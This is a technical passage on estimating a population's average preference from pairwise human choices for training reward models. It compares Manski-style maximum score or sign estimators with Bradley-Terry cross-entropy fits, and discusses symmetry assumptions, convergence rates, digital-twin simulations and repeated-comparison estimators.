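Econometricians have used the same idea for half a century. In *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, Charles Manski (1975) proposed choosing the parameters that predict the most choices correctly. He recalls in *The ET Interview* that he was looking for objective functions that seemed reasonable, when few econometricians understood maximum likelihood. One was the number of correct predictions made while ignoring the unobserved part of utility.

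*Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation* (Manski and Thompson, 1985) summarizes the theory. A person says yes when xβ + u is positive, where x describes the choice, β is a list of weights and u is everything unobserved. The method requires u to have a unique median of zero for every x, but the shape and spread of u can otherwise vary with x in any way. The probability of a yes is then above one half exactly when xβ is positive, and β maximizes the expected score, as does any positive multiple of β. According to Manski and Thompson, the 1975 paper only partly proved that the estimator converges to the direction of β. *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (Manski, 1985) completed the proof.

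To apply this to preference data, let β be the mean vector θ̄. The unobserved part u is then x·(θ − θ̄) plus the noise in the person's choice. Its spread grows with x, because differences in taste matter more when the answers differ more. The ordinary logit model used in the cross-entropy fit assumes that u has the same distribution for every x, so differences in taste violate its assumptions. They needn't violate Manski's assumptions, because u is symmetric with a median of zero if θ − θ̄ is symmetric.

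Manski's condition adds little generality over symmetry here. A lopsided distribution can have a median of zero, but if x can have any size, u has a median of zero for every x only when the deviations are symmetric. Changing the size of x changes how much the vote depends on large deviations relative to small ones, so a tie at every size of x rules out an imbalance among deviations of any size.

Manski and Thompson also simulated fitting a logit model when the spread of the noise depends on x. They used a constant and one variable, with equal true weights, and drew 1,000 samples for each setting. In one setting, the chance of a yes first rose with the variable and then fell back toward one half. The bias of the logit fit varied substantially with the pattern of noise and with where the variable was centered. The cross-entropy direction similarly depends on the choice of answer pairs.

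They also describe a version of the method for quantiles other than the median, in which a yes counts as evidence for a positive xβ only if its probability passes some other threshold, such as 60%. This version is poorly suited to protecting minorities because it leaves some pairs of answers unranked. The order of two answers in a comparison is arbitrary, so the same threshold has to apply to both. If one answer wins 55% of choices and its rival wins 45%, neither reaches 60%, and the rule ranks neither above the other. Only a threshold of one half ranks every pair that isn't tied.

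Manski's *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* also shows that the direction of β isn't identifiable if x is bounded and xβ stays away from zero, meaning no pair is close in average utility. Suppose one answer in each pair has exactly one unit more detail, and the answers differ by at most half a unit in warmth. If the mean weights are (1, b), the more detailed answer has the higher average utility in every pair for any b between −2 and 2, so we can't tell from the majorities whether people like warmth. A developer who only compares good answers with obviously bad ones has this problem. The standard fit would still return a single value for b, but that value would come from the sizes of the win rates, and differences in taste distort those.

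A finite collection of texts also gives x only a finite number of values, so a range of directions may fit the majorities equally well. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (2026) studies this situation and derives classification rules that minimize the largest possible regret over all parameter values consistent with the data, instead of picking one of them arbitrarily.

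### From the mean to the majority

A person picks answer 1 when her utility gap plus the noise in her choice is positive. So in any population, with or without symmetry, answer 1 wins the majority exactly when the median of this noisy gap, taken over people and moments, is positive. The sign rule fails when this median and the mean utility gap have opposite signs.

How far the median noisy gap lies from the mean depends on the amount of noise. If choices are very noisy, the median is close to the mean because the noise is symmetric and dominates the shape of the distribution. If choices are almost free of noise, the median noisy gap is the median person's utility gap, and the rule follows whatever most people prefer.

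In the earlier 70/30 example, answer 1 is worth 1 more than answer 2 to 70% of people and 3 less to the other 30%. The mean utility gap is −0.2, so answer 2 is better on average.

| Choice sharpness κ | Win rate of answer 1 | Median noisy gap | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49.1% | −0.18 | Answer 2 |
| 0.5 | 49.0% | −0.09 | Answer 2 |
| 0.69 | 50.0% | 0 | Tie |
| 1 | 52.6% | 0.17 | Answer 1 |
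| 2 | 61.7% | 0.54 | Answer 1 |
| 5 | 69.5% | 0.82 | Answer 1 |
| No noise | 70.0% | 1 | Answer 1 |

At κ = 1, the sign rule gives the same wrong ranking as the standard fit, because the two always agree when there is only one pair. Dividing everyone's utilities by five has the same effect on choices as setting κ to 0.2, and the rule then gives the right ranking. The two answers are chosen equally often overall at κ = log 2, where the majority picks answer 1 with probability 2/3 and the minority with probability 1/9.

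For fairly noisy choices, a short expansion of the logistic function gives an approximate formula:

median noisy gap ≈ mean gap − κ² × E[e³] / 12.

The term E[e³] measures how lopsided the deviations are. It is zero when they are symmetric and negative when a few people lose far more than the average. In the 70/30 example it is −5.4, so at κ = 0.2 the formula predicts a median 0.018 above the mean, which matches the table. The variance of the deviations doesn't appear in the formula, so at this level of approximation people can disagree a lot without biasing the rule if their deviations are symmetric. The direction of the cross-entropy fit to a linear model, however, does depend on the variances and covariances of people's weights.

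The formula also implies that more careful data collection, which normally improves a dataset, can make the ranking worse in a lopsided population. Better instructions and more careful annotators make choices sharper, and sharper choices move the sign rule away from the average and toward the majority. In the 70/30 example, replacing careless annotators with careful ones would change the developer's ranking from right to wrong.

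In a linear model, making two answers more alike has the same effect as making choices noisier, because only the product κ x·θ matters. A developer can therefore check the rule without information about individuals. If heterogeneity is symmetric, shrinking x never changes which answer the majority prefers. In the three-type example of the previous section, the answer with more of the feature wins the majority at x = 0.5 but loses it at x = 2. A developer who saw such a reversal would know that the population isn't symmetric.

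If the majority stays the same as x shrinks to zero, it agrees with the average even if the population is lopsided, because the win rate near zero depends only on the mean. But confirming that the majority stays the same takes many comparisons of very similar answers, which the sign rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Testing a few intermediate sizes of x takes fewer comparisons but could miss a reversal closer to zero.

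### When symmetry is plausible

The best case is the Gaussian mixed logit, a standard model in econometrics in which people's weights follow a normal distribution. Every combination of these weights is also normal, so the utility gap between any two answers is symmetric whatever the variances and correlations. The sign estimator is therefore unbiased in this model, while the standard fit needs the eigenvector condition described earlier to be unbiased.

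A normal distribution is a reasonable guess if a person's taste is the sum of many small, independent influences, such as how much they value brevity, humor or examples. It is less reasonable when nearly everyone's weight on a feature has the same sign. Because hardly anyone likes to pay more, econometricians often give the weight on price a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on one side. Many flaws in an answer are similar to price, since hardly anyone likes them.

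Suppose answer 1 is livelier than answer 2, which adds 1 to its utility for everyone, but it also includes a graphic detail that everyone dislikes. The amount by which the detail lowers utility is lognormal across people, with a median of 0.5 and a mean of 1.54. Answer 1 is then worse on average by 0.54, but it wins about 52% of choices, because the people who dislike the detail most pull down the mean but get only one vote each.

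Serious harm to a small group is the clearest violation of symmetry. An answer might be better than its rival by 0.5 on average but worse by 50 for 1% of people, because it leaves out a warning they need. Symmetry would require another 1% to gain 51 from the same omission, and it's hard to see why anyone would. The Pell Grant example has the same structure.

The rule can also fail, less obviously, when people split into two opposed camps. Symmetry holds if the camps are equally large, but a small imbalance in size can break the rule when both sides feel strongly. Suppose one camp gains 4 from answer 1 and the other loses 5. With equal camps, the average advantage is −0.5 and the win rate is 49.4%, so the rule is right. If the first camp grows to 51%, the average advantage is still negative, at −0.41, but the win rate rises to 50.4% and the rule is wrong. Nearly everyone chooses the answer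 they prefer, so the win rate is close to the first camp's share of the population.

Aouad and colleagues write in a lay summary that their method recovers the direction of the average preference "under natural conditions". Calling the conditions natural seems fair for differences in style. It is much harder to defend when the stakes are very unequal between people, which is also when the average and the majority are most likely to conflict. They also write that the standard approach gives strong preferences too little influence. The sign estimator corrects this only by relying on symmetry, since it doesn't measure how strong anyone's preferences are.

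### Majority cycles

Majorities don't always add up to a ranking. Suppose three equally large groups value answers A, B and C as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to group 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to group 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Utility to group 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two groups prefer A to B by 1 and the third prefers B to A by 2, so A wins 52.7% of choices against B. Likewise, B wins 52.7% against C, and C wins 52.7% against A. All three answers have the same average utility, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

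Under symmetric heterogeneity, majority preferences can't form a cycle, because they follow average utility, which ranks the answers in a single order. A cycle too large to be chance is therefore evidence against symmetry. The absence of cycles is much weaker evidence for symmetry. The 70/30 example has no cycle because it has only two answers, yet its majority and mean disagree.

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in pairwise comparisons. If one exists and the data includes every pair, a sufficiently flexible sign estimator ranks it first, because moving it to the top of a ranking can only increase the number of correct predictions. Under symmetry, it also has the highest average utility. Kim and colleagues mainly aim for proportional representation, but they include a setting that gradually moves their policy toward the Condorcet winner, so a developer can choose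 a compromise between the two aims.

For the same reason, the sign estimator never ranks an answer first if that answer loses to all the others. The limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for methods with this property therefore applies to it, even when each person makes many comparisons.

When the majorities form a cycle, the sign estimator has to overrule at least one of them. It picks the ranking that agrees with the most choices in the data, which is Kemeny's rule from voting theory if every pair appears equally often. If the pairs appear at different rates, the estimator overrules the majority whose reversal loses the fewest correct predictions. In the example, the three majorities are equally large, so it overrules the one for the pair that appears least often. If that pair is C and A, then A comes first, and if it is A and B, then B does. The developer's choice of comparisons then determines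 the winner, as it can with the Borda score.

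## Estimating the mean direction from signs: rates, optimisation and experiments

With unlimited data and symmetric heterogeneity, the sign estimator finds the mean utility direction exactly. With n comparisons, it picks the direction θ that minimizes the empirical 0-1 loss

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ (2yᵢ − 1) sign(xᵢ·θ),

which is the share of choices that θ predicts wrongly minus the share it predicts correctly. Aouad and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that, with high probability, the angle between the estimate and the true direction is at most about

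(K/C₀)^(2/3) × (d/n)^(1/3),

where d is the number of features and K and C₀ do not depend on n. (The full bound has some smaller terms.) The error shrinks with the cube root of the amount of data, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons. The random error of the cross-entropy fit shrinks with the square root, so halving that takes only four times as many.

### Where the cube root comes from

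A candidate direction at a small angle α from the true one disagrees with it only about pairs in the narrow wedges between their dividing lines, and the share of pairs in those wedges is proportional to α. These pairs lie near the line where the two answers have equal average utility, so the majority's margin on them is also proportional to α. The candidate's expected loss therefore exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to α².

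The noise in this comparison depends on the same wedges. About nα of the n labels fall inside them, and each is nearly a coin toss, so their total fluctuates by about √(nα) and the average loss by about √(α/n). With d features, the fluctuation is about K√(dα/n), and we can't rule out the candidate until the excess loss C₀α² is larger than this. Solving for α gives the bound above. With a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, the excess is also proportional to α², but the fluctuation is proportional to α/√n, which gives the faster square-root rate.

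For example, in the earlier population with half the people at θ = (2, −1) and half at (0, 1), an error of α radians in the direction reduces predictive accuracy by about 0.058α² if x has independent standard normal components. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each method, using large-sample approximations.

| Comparisons | Sign estimator | Cross-entropy fit |
|---|---|---|
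| 1,000 | 13° | 14° |
| 10,000 | 6° | 13° |
| 100,000 | 3° | 13° |
| 1,000,000 | 1° | 13° |

The cross-entropy fit soon stops improving because of its 13-degree bias. But with fewer than about 800 comparisons, it is the more accurate of the two because its estimates are less noisy.

### What the constants hide

The factor (d/n)^(1/3) grows slowly with the number of features, which is much better than methods that estimate the whole distribution of tastes. With 2,880 features and 200,000 comparisons, it is 0.24 radians, or 14 degrees. But K and C₀ also depend on d, and C₀ can be very small.

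C₀ measures how quickly the expected loss rises as the direction moves away from the true one. It is proportional to the density of pairs near x = 0 multiplied by the volume of the region where that density is guaranteed. With 10 features, halving the radius of this region divides its volume by 1,024, which multiplies the bound on the angle by about 100. C₀ also shrinks if few people are close to the average. The theorem requires that, in every direction, some fixed share of people deviate from the mean by no more than about a third of its length. A normal distribution always satisfies this. The two-type population above does not, so the theorem gives no bound for it, although the estimator works well there.

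The theorem also applies only once the error is below 45 degrees, and it doesn't specify how much data that takes. It assumes, too, that a newly drawn person makes each comparison. Only 115 people labeled the HH dataset, so even a perfect method could recover only the mean of those 115. If people's weights on some attribute have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, the mean weight of 115 people typically differs from the population mean by 0.28, however many comparisons each person makes.

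### Cube-root asymptotics and Horowitz's smoothing

Econometricians already knew the cube-root rate from Manski's maximum score estimator. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) credits the result to Cavanagh in 1987 and to Kim and Pollard in 1990, and attributes the slow rate to maximizing a step function. *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016) lists Kim and Pollard's conditions. Besides Manski's median condition, x must have a bounded, smooth density, with its directions spread continuously over the sphere. Aouad and colleagues add an explicit finite-sample bound and show that a mixed population of logistic choosers can satisfy the conditions.

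Kim and Pollard also found that the errors don't follow a normal distribution, even in large samples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* that the usual bootstrap, which refits the model on resampled data and measures how much the estimates vary, gives wrong error bars here. Valid alternatives, such as refitting on smaller subsamples, usually require extra tuning.

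The error distribution also changes when observations share random influences, as comparisons would if they shared an annotator or a prompt. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) shows that the estimator's errors can then be normally distributed in large samples, but that the cube-root behavior returns when the shared influences have no effect on the score.

In 1992 Joel Horowitz improved the rate by replacing the step with a smooth curve that gets steeper as the sample grows. With a normal curve, the error shrinks as n^(−2/5), according to *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020), so halving it takes 5.7 times as much data instead of eight. If the distribution of the noise is smoother, the rate can come closer to n^(−1/2). The estimation errors are also normally distributed, and the bootstrap works. Horowitz notes in his *ET Interview* that the method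 needs stronger assumptions than the original, and that it doesn't converge to the right answer if the steepness stays fixed.

### Training with a smoothed sign

Smoothing also helps with optimization, because the 0-1 loss is hard to minimize exactly. Each pair divides the possible directions into those that favor answer 1 and those that favor answer 2. With 10 features, 10,000 pairs can divide them into as many as 5 × 10³⁰ regions. The loss is constant inside each region, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to choose which way to move. Minimizing this loss is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, although integer programming can handle small problems.

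Aouad and colleagues therefore replace sign(t) with 2σ(st) − 1, where t is the difference in score and s (λ in the paper) sets the steepness. This function rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and approaches the sign function as s grows. In a linear model, training goes as follows.

1. Set s to 1 and choose a starting vector θ.
2. Draw a batch of comparisons and compute t = x·θ for each.
3. Compute the average of −(2y − 1)(2σ(st) − 1).
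4. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers this average.
5. Repeat, multiplying s by 1.02 as training proceeds until it reaches 15.

For a neural reward model, t is the difference between the two answers' scores, and the rest is the same. A developer only has to change the loss function in an existing training program.

The new loss changes which comparisons most influence training. Suppose the model scores answer 1 four points below answer 2, but the person chose answer 1. Cross-entropy's gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. With s = 5, the smoothed sign loss has a gradient of about 0.00000002, so the comparison has almost no effect. When the two scores are equal, the gradients are 0.5 for cross-entropy and 2.5 for the smoothed loss. The smoothed loss therefore gives the most weight to pairs with nearly equal scores, where a small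 change in direction can change the predicted winner. But the loss isn't convex, so training can get stuck in a poor solution. Starting with a smaller s gives pairs with larger score gaps more influence early in training.

A gentle slope also brings back the bias of the standard fit. When s is small, 2σ(st) − 1 is close to st/2, so among vectors of a fixed length, the loss is lowest in the direction of E[(2y − 1)x]. If x has independent standard normal components, this vector equals 2E[w(θ)θ] by Stein's lemma, which is the weighted mean whose direction the cross-entropy fit recovers. Raising s moves the solution from that direction toward the sign estimator's. In the two-type example, with unlimited data and θ held at length 1, the error falls as s rises, as follows.

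| Steepness s | Error in direction |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 13° |
| 1 | 10.5° |
| 5 | 2.5° |
| 15 | 0.4° |

Aouad and colleagues report that values of s in the low tens are enough, and the example is consistent with this. But the right value depends on the size of the score differences t, because only the product st matters. If the differences were ten times smaller, s = 15 would have the same effect as s = 1.5 does here, and most of the bias would remain. When the length of θ is not fixed, training can also sharpen the curve by making θ longer.

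### Why a convex loss brings the bias back

When the 0-1 loss is hard to minimise, the usual approach is to replace it with a convex loss, whose local minima are all global. The most common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−(2y − 1)t)), but this is exactly the cross-entropy loss of the Bradley-Terry model, so minimising it gives the standard Bradley-Terry fit. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) makes the same point about policies, where replacing the 0-1 loss with the logistic loss gives DPO.

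A well-known justification for the substitution in machine learning is that minimizing the logistic loss gives the right winner on every pair if the model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately. A linear model isn't that flexible, so the standard fit can reverse some majorities.

Liu and colleagues give two conditions under which a convex loss still succeeds. First, the win rate must depend on x only through x·b, where b is the vector to be estimated. Second, among pairs with the same x·b, the average of every other linear combination of features must be proportional to x·b. The second condition holds if x is normally distributed with mean zero. When both hold, a method such as logistic regression recovers the direction of b at the square-root rate, with ordinary error bars.

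Differences in taste usually violate the first requirement. In the two-type population, answer 1 has an average advantage of 0.2 both when x = (0.2, 0) and when x = (0.2, −1), but it wins 54.9% of comparisons in the first case and 53.6% in the second. The second win rate is closer to one half because people disagree more about that pair.

### The digital-twin experiment

Nobody knows the true mean utility of a real population, so Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated people. They started from 200 of the "digital twins" built by Toubia and colleagues. Each twin is a language model given one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and such twins reportedly predict the person's answers to other questions with about 88% accuracy. Half of the 200 were chosen as representatives of 100 clusters of similar people, and the rest were chosen at random.

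The answer pairs were 43,834 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH. For each twin and pair, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of the person's survey results and asked which answer would be more helpful to that person. They recorded the probabilities it gave to the replies "1" and "2" instead of a single choice. For example, given two responses to someone whose boss is mean, one twin chose the first with probability 85% and another with probability 50%. On a random pair, two random twins differed by 10 percentage points on average.

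They then represented each answer by 2,880 features from the last hidden layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, and fitted a utility vector to each twin's probabilities. They treated the mean of the 200 vectors as the truth and generated choices from the individual vectors. Both estimators used only the choices. The results are averages over 20 runs.

With 200,000 comparisons, the standard fit was 63 degrees from the true direction and the sign estimator was 41 degrees from it. The standard fit ranked 11.6% of the answer pairs differently from the true mean utility, compared with 8.2% for the sign estimator. The researchers also scaled up the twins' deviations from the mean to test both methods under more disagreement.

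| Variance of deviations | Angle, standard fit | Angle, sign estimator | Pairs misranked, standard fit | Pairs misranked, sign estimator | Reduction in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% | 29% |
| 4× | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% | 29% |
| 8× | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% | 35% |
| 12× | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% | 38% |

The paper's figures don't quite agree. The main text reports a 40% reduction in misranked pairs, from roughly 13% to less than 8%, but the appendix table shows a 29% reduction for the same population. The abstract reports a drop from 12% to 8%, a reduction of a third. The quoted sample size of 200,000 comparisons also doesn't match the description of the data, in which 4,000 simulated users make five comparisons each, for a total of 20,000.

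An error of 41 degrees is still large. If feature differences were equally common in every direction, it would misrank 23% of pairs. The actual figure is much lower because answers vary mostly along directions where the estimate is more accurate. If the error kept shrinking at the cube-root rate, reaching 10 degrees would take about 14 million comparisons. The error might never fall that far, because the twins' utilities may not be symmetric around their mean. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't satisfy their assumptions and see the result as a sign of robustness.

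### How much of the gain comes from heterogeneity

It is harder to tell from the table why the sign estimator did better. When people's utilities differ only slightly, the bias this causes in the standard cross-entropy fit is roughly proportional to the variance of those utilities. Here, increasing the variance from 1 to 12 times its original level added 11 degrees to the standard fit's error, or about one degree for each multiple of the original variance. If that trend held down to zero variance, the standard fit would still be about 62 degrees off and the sign estimator about 41. But at zero variance every twin would have the same utilities, so the Bradley-Terry model would be correct and the standard fit would have no such bias. Removing that bias therefore can't explain the remaining 21-degree gap.

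This suggests that differences in taste explain little of the 22-degree gap in the original population. The training procedure may explain more of it. The selected learning rate was 0.01 for the sign estimator, the highest value the researchers tried, and 0.0001 for the standard fit. With 2,880 correlated features, the size and number of steps can determine which directions a model learns. A run in which every twin had the same utility vector would show how much of the gap remains without differences in taste, but the table includes no population with less variation than the original.

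The change in the gap as the variance rises supports the theory better. The sign estimator's advantage in misranked pairs grows from 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points, as expected if it handles heterogeneity better. But its advantage in angle grows only from 22 to 25 degrees, and shrinks slightly as a percentage of the standard fit's error.

The simulated tastes may also be unrealistic. The strength of a twin's preference comes from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to the replies "1" and "2", which may have little to do with how much the real person would care. The linear utilities also fit those probabilities loosely. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, was 0.08 between the fitted and actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Aouad and colleagues consider this a good fit. However, predicting 50% where the twin's probability is 86% would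 give about the same divergence, and that error is several times the average difference between two twins. The fit could still capture how twins differ if it makes similar errors for all of them. In any case, the experiment tests whether a method can recover the mean of 200 fitted vectors, and does not test whether those vectors describe real people, which would be harder to check.

### Comparison with expectation-maximization

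A developer who knows which choices came from the same person could instead model the groups directly. The researchers tried this with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm adapted from MaxMin-RLHF. The algorithm assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's choices, refits each group's Bradley-Terry model, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Averaging the groups' utility vectors gives an estimate of the population mean.

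With two groups, EM improved on the standard fit, but its performance got worse with three or five. The sign estimator beat all three versions without using any information about who made each choice. The researchers suggest that splitting the users leaves too little data for each group, or that the algorithm settles on a poor solution.

Five choices per user are also too few to assign people to groups reliably. Suppose one group picks the first answer with probability 55% on every pair and the other with probability 45%, a difference equal to the average gap between two twins. Even an algorithm given these probabilities would assign a user to the right group only 59% of the time from five choices. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how EM performs when annotators give dozens of labels each.

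The averaging step is also ambiguous. The text weights each group by its number of users, but the pseudocode weights all groups equally, which would distort the mean if the groups differ in size. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) instead aim for a single policy that limits the largest regret of any group.

### Tests on human feedback

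The version of the paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 adds tests on real human-feedback datasets. In its lay summary, Aouad and colleagues report that the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model groups of users. The summary doesn't give the size of the improvement. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

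Better predictions on real data would be evidence that the smoothed loss trains well, but they can't show that the estimator is closer to average utility. The sign estimator is designed to predict as many choices as possible, so it should do well on this measure whether or not people's utilities are symmetric. In the earlier 70/30 example, the ranking that predicts the most choices is the wrong one. A test of average utility would need separate information about how strong people's preferences are.

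### Methods for an unknown link function

Kallus relaxes a different assumption of the standard fit, that the logistic function converts a difference in reward into a choice probability. Kallus allows this conversion, called the link function, to be an unknown increasing function F, but assumes that F is the same for every pair and that one reward function describes the population. The probability of choosing answer 1 is then F(r₁ − r₂).

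The paper develops three ways to train a policy under this assumption. The first fits the best increasing curve to the choices for each candidate policy and selects the policy with the highest likelihood. The second estimates the curve by averaging choices among pairs with similar predicted reward differences, and is designed so that errors in the curve affect the result less. The third takes any two recorded choices, subtracts the loser's predicted reward from the winner's in each, and checks whether the sum of the two differences is positive.

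The paired method, which compares pairs of comparisons, avoids the cube-root rate. The sign estimator checks every reward difference against zero, while the paired method in effect checks each difference against many thresholds set by the other comparisons, which smooths out the step. For simple classes of policies, the paired method's error shrinks at nearly the square-root rate.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per run, Kallus used the link

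F(u) = ½σ(4(u − δ)) + ½σ(4(u + δ)),

which is logistic when δ = 0. All the methods did well in that case. As δ grew to 1.5, DPO got worse, while the method that estimates the curve by averaging did best throughout. The paired method also lost ground, because its practical version replaces the step with a logistic loss. A small test with Qwen3-0.6B, in which a reward model supplied the preferences for 5,000 prompts, gave broadly similar results. There the paired method was the most stable of the three.

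This link also describes a mixed population. If everyone has a choice sharpness of 4, and half the people value answer 1 δ more than average and half δ less, their combined win rate is F(u), where u is the average advantage of answer 1. An unknown link can therefore account for differences in taste if people's deviations from the average have the same distribution on every pair. In a linear model the deviations change with x, so pairs with the same average advantage can have different win rates, which no single link can fit.

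Kallus also considers this more general case, under Manski's median condition. We can then learn little from the choices beyond which answer has the higher average utility. This is enough to determine the direction if the reward is linear. If the reward is flexible, many functions give the same winners but different reward differences, and they can lead to different policies even with the same limit on KL divergence.

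## What further data about each person makes possible

The sign estimator has to assume symmetry because one anonymous choice shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. A developer can drop that assumption by collecting a little more data from each person. The extra data can be repeated choices between the same two answers, the time a person takes to decide, a second label linked to the first, or a ranking of several answers. Using any of these requires other assumptions, some as demanding as symmetry.

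### Asking the same question several times

If a person compares the same two answers many times, the share of times she picks answer 1 approaches σ(κu), where u is her utility gap. Taking the log-odds of that share and dividing by κ gives u, and averaging u over people gives the population's mean gap, however the gaps are distributed. With few repeats, though, she may pick the same answer every time, which makes the log-odds infinite.

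Aiyer and Shao avoid this by replacing logarithms with harmonic numbers, H_j = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, with H₀ = 0. If a person picks answer 1 in W of k comparisons (the paper writes d for k), the estimate of her gap is

(H_W − H_(k−W)) / κ.

If κ = 1 and the true gap is 2, she picks answer 1 with probability 88.1%. One comparison gives an estimate of 1 or −1, so the estimate averages 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.76. With three comparisons, the estimate is ±1.83 if she always picks the same answer and ±0.5 if she splits 2 to 1. She picks answer 1 three times with probability 68.3%, twice with 27.7%, once with 3.8% and never with 0.2%, so the estimate averages 1.37.

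These averages are the first terms of an infinite series. If p is the probability that she picks answer 1, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ_j (pʲ − (1 − p)ʲ) / j,

and the average estimate from k comparisons is exactly the first k terms, divided by κ. Here the terms are 0.76, 0.38, 0.23 and so on. Ten comparisons give an average of 1.87, and 20 give 1.98.

The missing terms matter more for strong preferences, so a short series has the same kind of bias as single choices. In the earlier example, 70% of people have a gap of 1 and 30% have a gap of −3.

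| Comparisons per person | Average estimate, the 70% | Average estimate, the 30% | Average estimate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −1.65 | +0.08 |
| 7 | 0.97 | −2.23 | +0.01 |
| 8 | 0.98 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −2.78 | −0.13 |
| Unlimited | 1 | −3 | −0.20 |

The ranking becomes correct only at eight comparisons. Going from one comparison to two never changes the ranking, because the second term is always half the first.

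No other method can always make good use of a second answer either. The earlier population with three types has a win rate of 50% and an average gap of 0.36, and its mirror image has an average gap of −0.36. If everyone answers twice, both populations produce the same data, because in each, the share who pick answer 1 both times equals the share who pick answer 2 both times. A third answer distinguishes them, because 25.7% of people in the original population pick answer 1 all three times and 21.2% pick answer 2 all three times, and these figures are reversed in the mirror image.

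### How many repeats are enough

Aiyer and Shao apply this to ranking language models by average utility. They limit utilities to between 0 and 1 and write Δ for the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. The number of repeats needed depends on how one combines the answers.

One method is to fit each person's gap by maximum likelihood, restricted to the possible range from −1 to 1, and average the results. The estimates are biased for people at the edge of the range. If someone's true gap is 1, noise can lower her estimate but can't raise it. With κ = 1 and 100 repeats, her estimate is too low by about 0.09 on average. This bias shrinks only as 1/√k, while the bias for people well inside the range is much smaller, of order 1/k. If about a third of people are at 1 and the rest are at −0.5, the population is almost tied, so the bias at the edge can reverse its ranking.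 The method therefore needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats.

The harmonic estimator needs only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, because the missing terms of its series shrink exponentially. When κ = 1 and no gap exceeds 1, each additional repeat reduces the remaining error by more than a quarter.

For any method, the number of choices needed from each person grows at least logarithmically in the inverse of the mean utility gap whose sign is to be determined. If someone picks answer 1 with probability p, any sequence of k choices that includes answer 1 w times has probability pʷ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʷ, which is a polynomial of degree k in p. The data therefore reveal only the averages over people of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. A person's utility gap is the log-odds of p, which is not a polynomial, so two populations can share all of these averages and still have mean utility gaps with opposite signs. Aiyer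 and Shao prove that such pairs exist for every k, and that the largest gaps possible in them shrink no faster than exponentially in k.

The constant multiplying the logarithm is large when some people feel strongly. If gaps can reach 3, each further repeat eventually removes only about 5% of the remaining error, and if they can reach 10, it removes about 0.005%. In practice the guarantee is useful only when nobody's choices are close to certain. The strong preferences that single choices underweight also take the most repeats to measure.

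### Stopping at random

If a few people answer many times, most people don't need to. The probability that someone picks answer 1 in each of her first j comparisons is pʲ, so the series has a simple unbiased estimate. For each j, the developer adds 1/j if her first j choices were all answer 1, subtracts 1/j if they were all answer 2, and otherwise adds nothing. To avoid asking forever, the developer decides at random when to stop and divides each term by the probability of reaching it, a technique called Russian roulette.

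In the version that Aiyer and Shao tested with κ = 1, everyone makes one comparison, 43% make a second, 25% a third, 16% a fourth, and so on up to a fixed maximum. The average number of comparisons per person stays below 2.4 however high the maximum is. The maximum must still grow with log(1/Δ), so the developer has to guess Δ in advance. Another version has no maximum, so it needs no guess, and its average is also constant.

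In their simulations, the number of repeats needed to rank five models correctly depends on the method. The table gives this number for each method, assuming unlimited people and a population with two strongly opposed groups.

| Δ | Averaging restricted fits | Harmonic estimator | Random stopping, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.1 |
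| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |

In a further simulation using votes from Arena, the researchers grouped prompts into 30 clusters, fitted a Bradley-Terry model in each, and rescaled the scores of five language models so that Δ was 0.005. With the actual mix of prompts, one comparison was enough for all three methods in the table. They then reweighted the clusters to distort the restricted fits as much as possible without changing any model's average utility. The restricted fits then needed 96 repeats, while the other two methods needed four, or 1.8 on average with random stopping. The differences are between topics rather than people, so we can infer little from the result about how much tastes vary among Arena's users. But it suggests that single votes can be enough when a population's mix of preferences isn't especially unfavorable.

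Even with more repeats, the estimators need data from many people. With the misleading mix and 32 repeats, the harmonic estimator found the full ranking in 60% of runs with 100,000 samples and in nearly all runs with a million. Random stopping, with a maximum of 32 repeats, found it in 64% of runs with a million samples. For a similar success rate, random stopping therefore used fewer comparisons than the harmonic estimator (about 2.3 million against 3.2 million) but ten times as many samples.

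All of this assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, as if she had forgotten the earlier ones. If everyone repeats her first answer, each estimate is H_k or −H_k, and the average has the same sign as the majority vote. The developer would then have paid for k answers from each person but learned no more than from one. Waiting a few days between repeats helps, but it makes each comparison more expensive.

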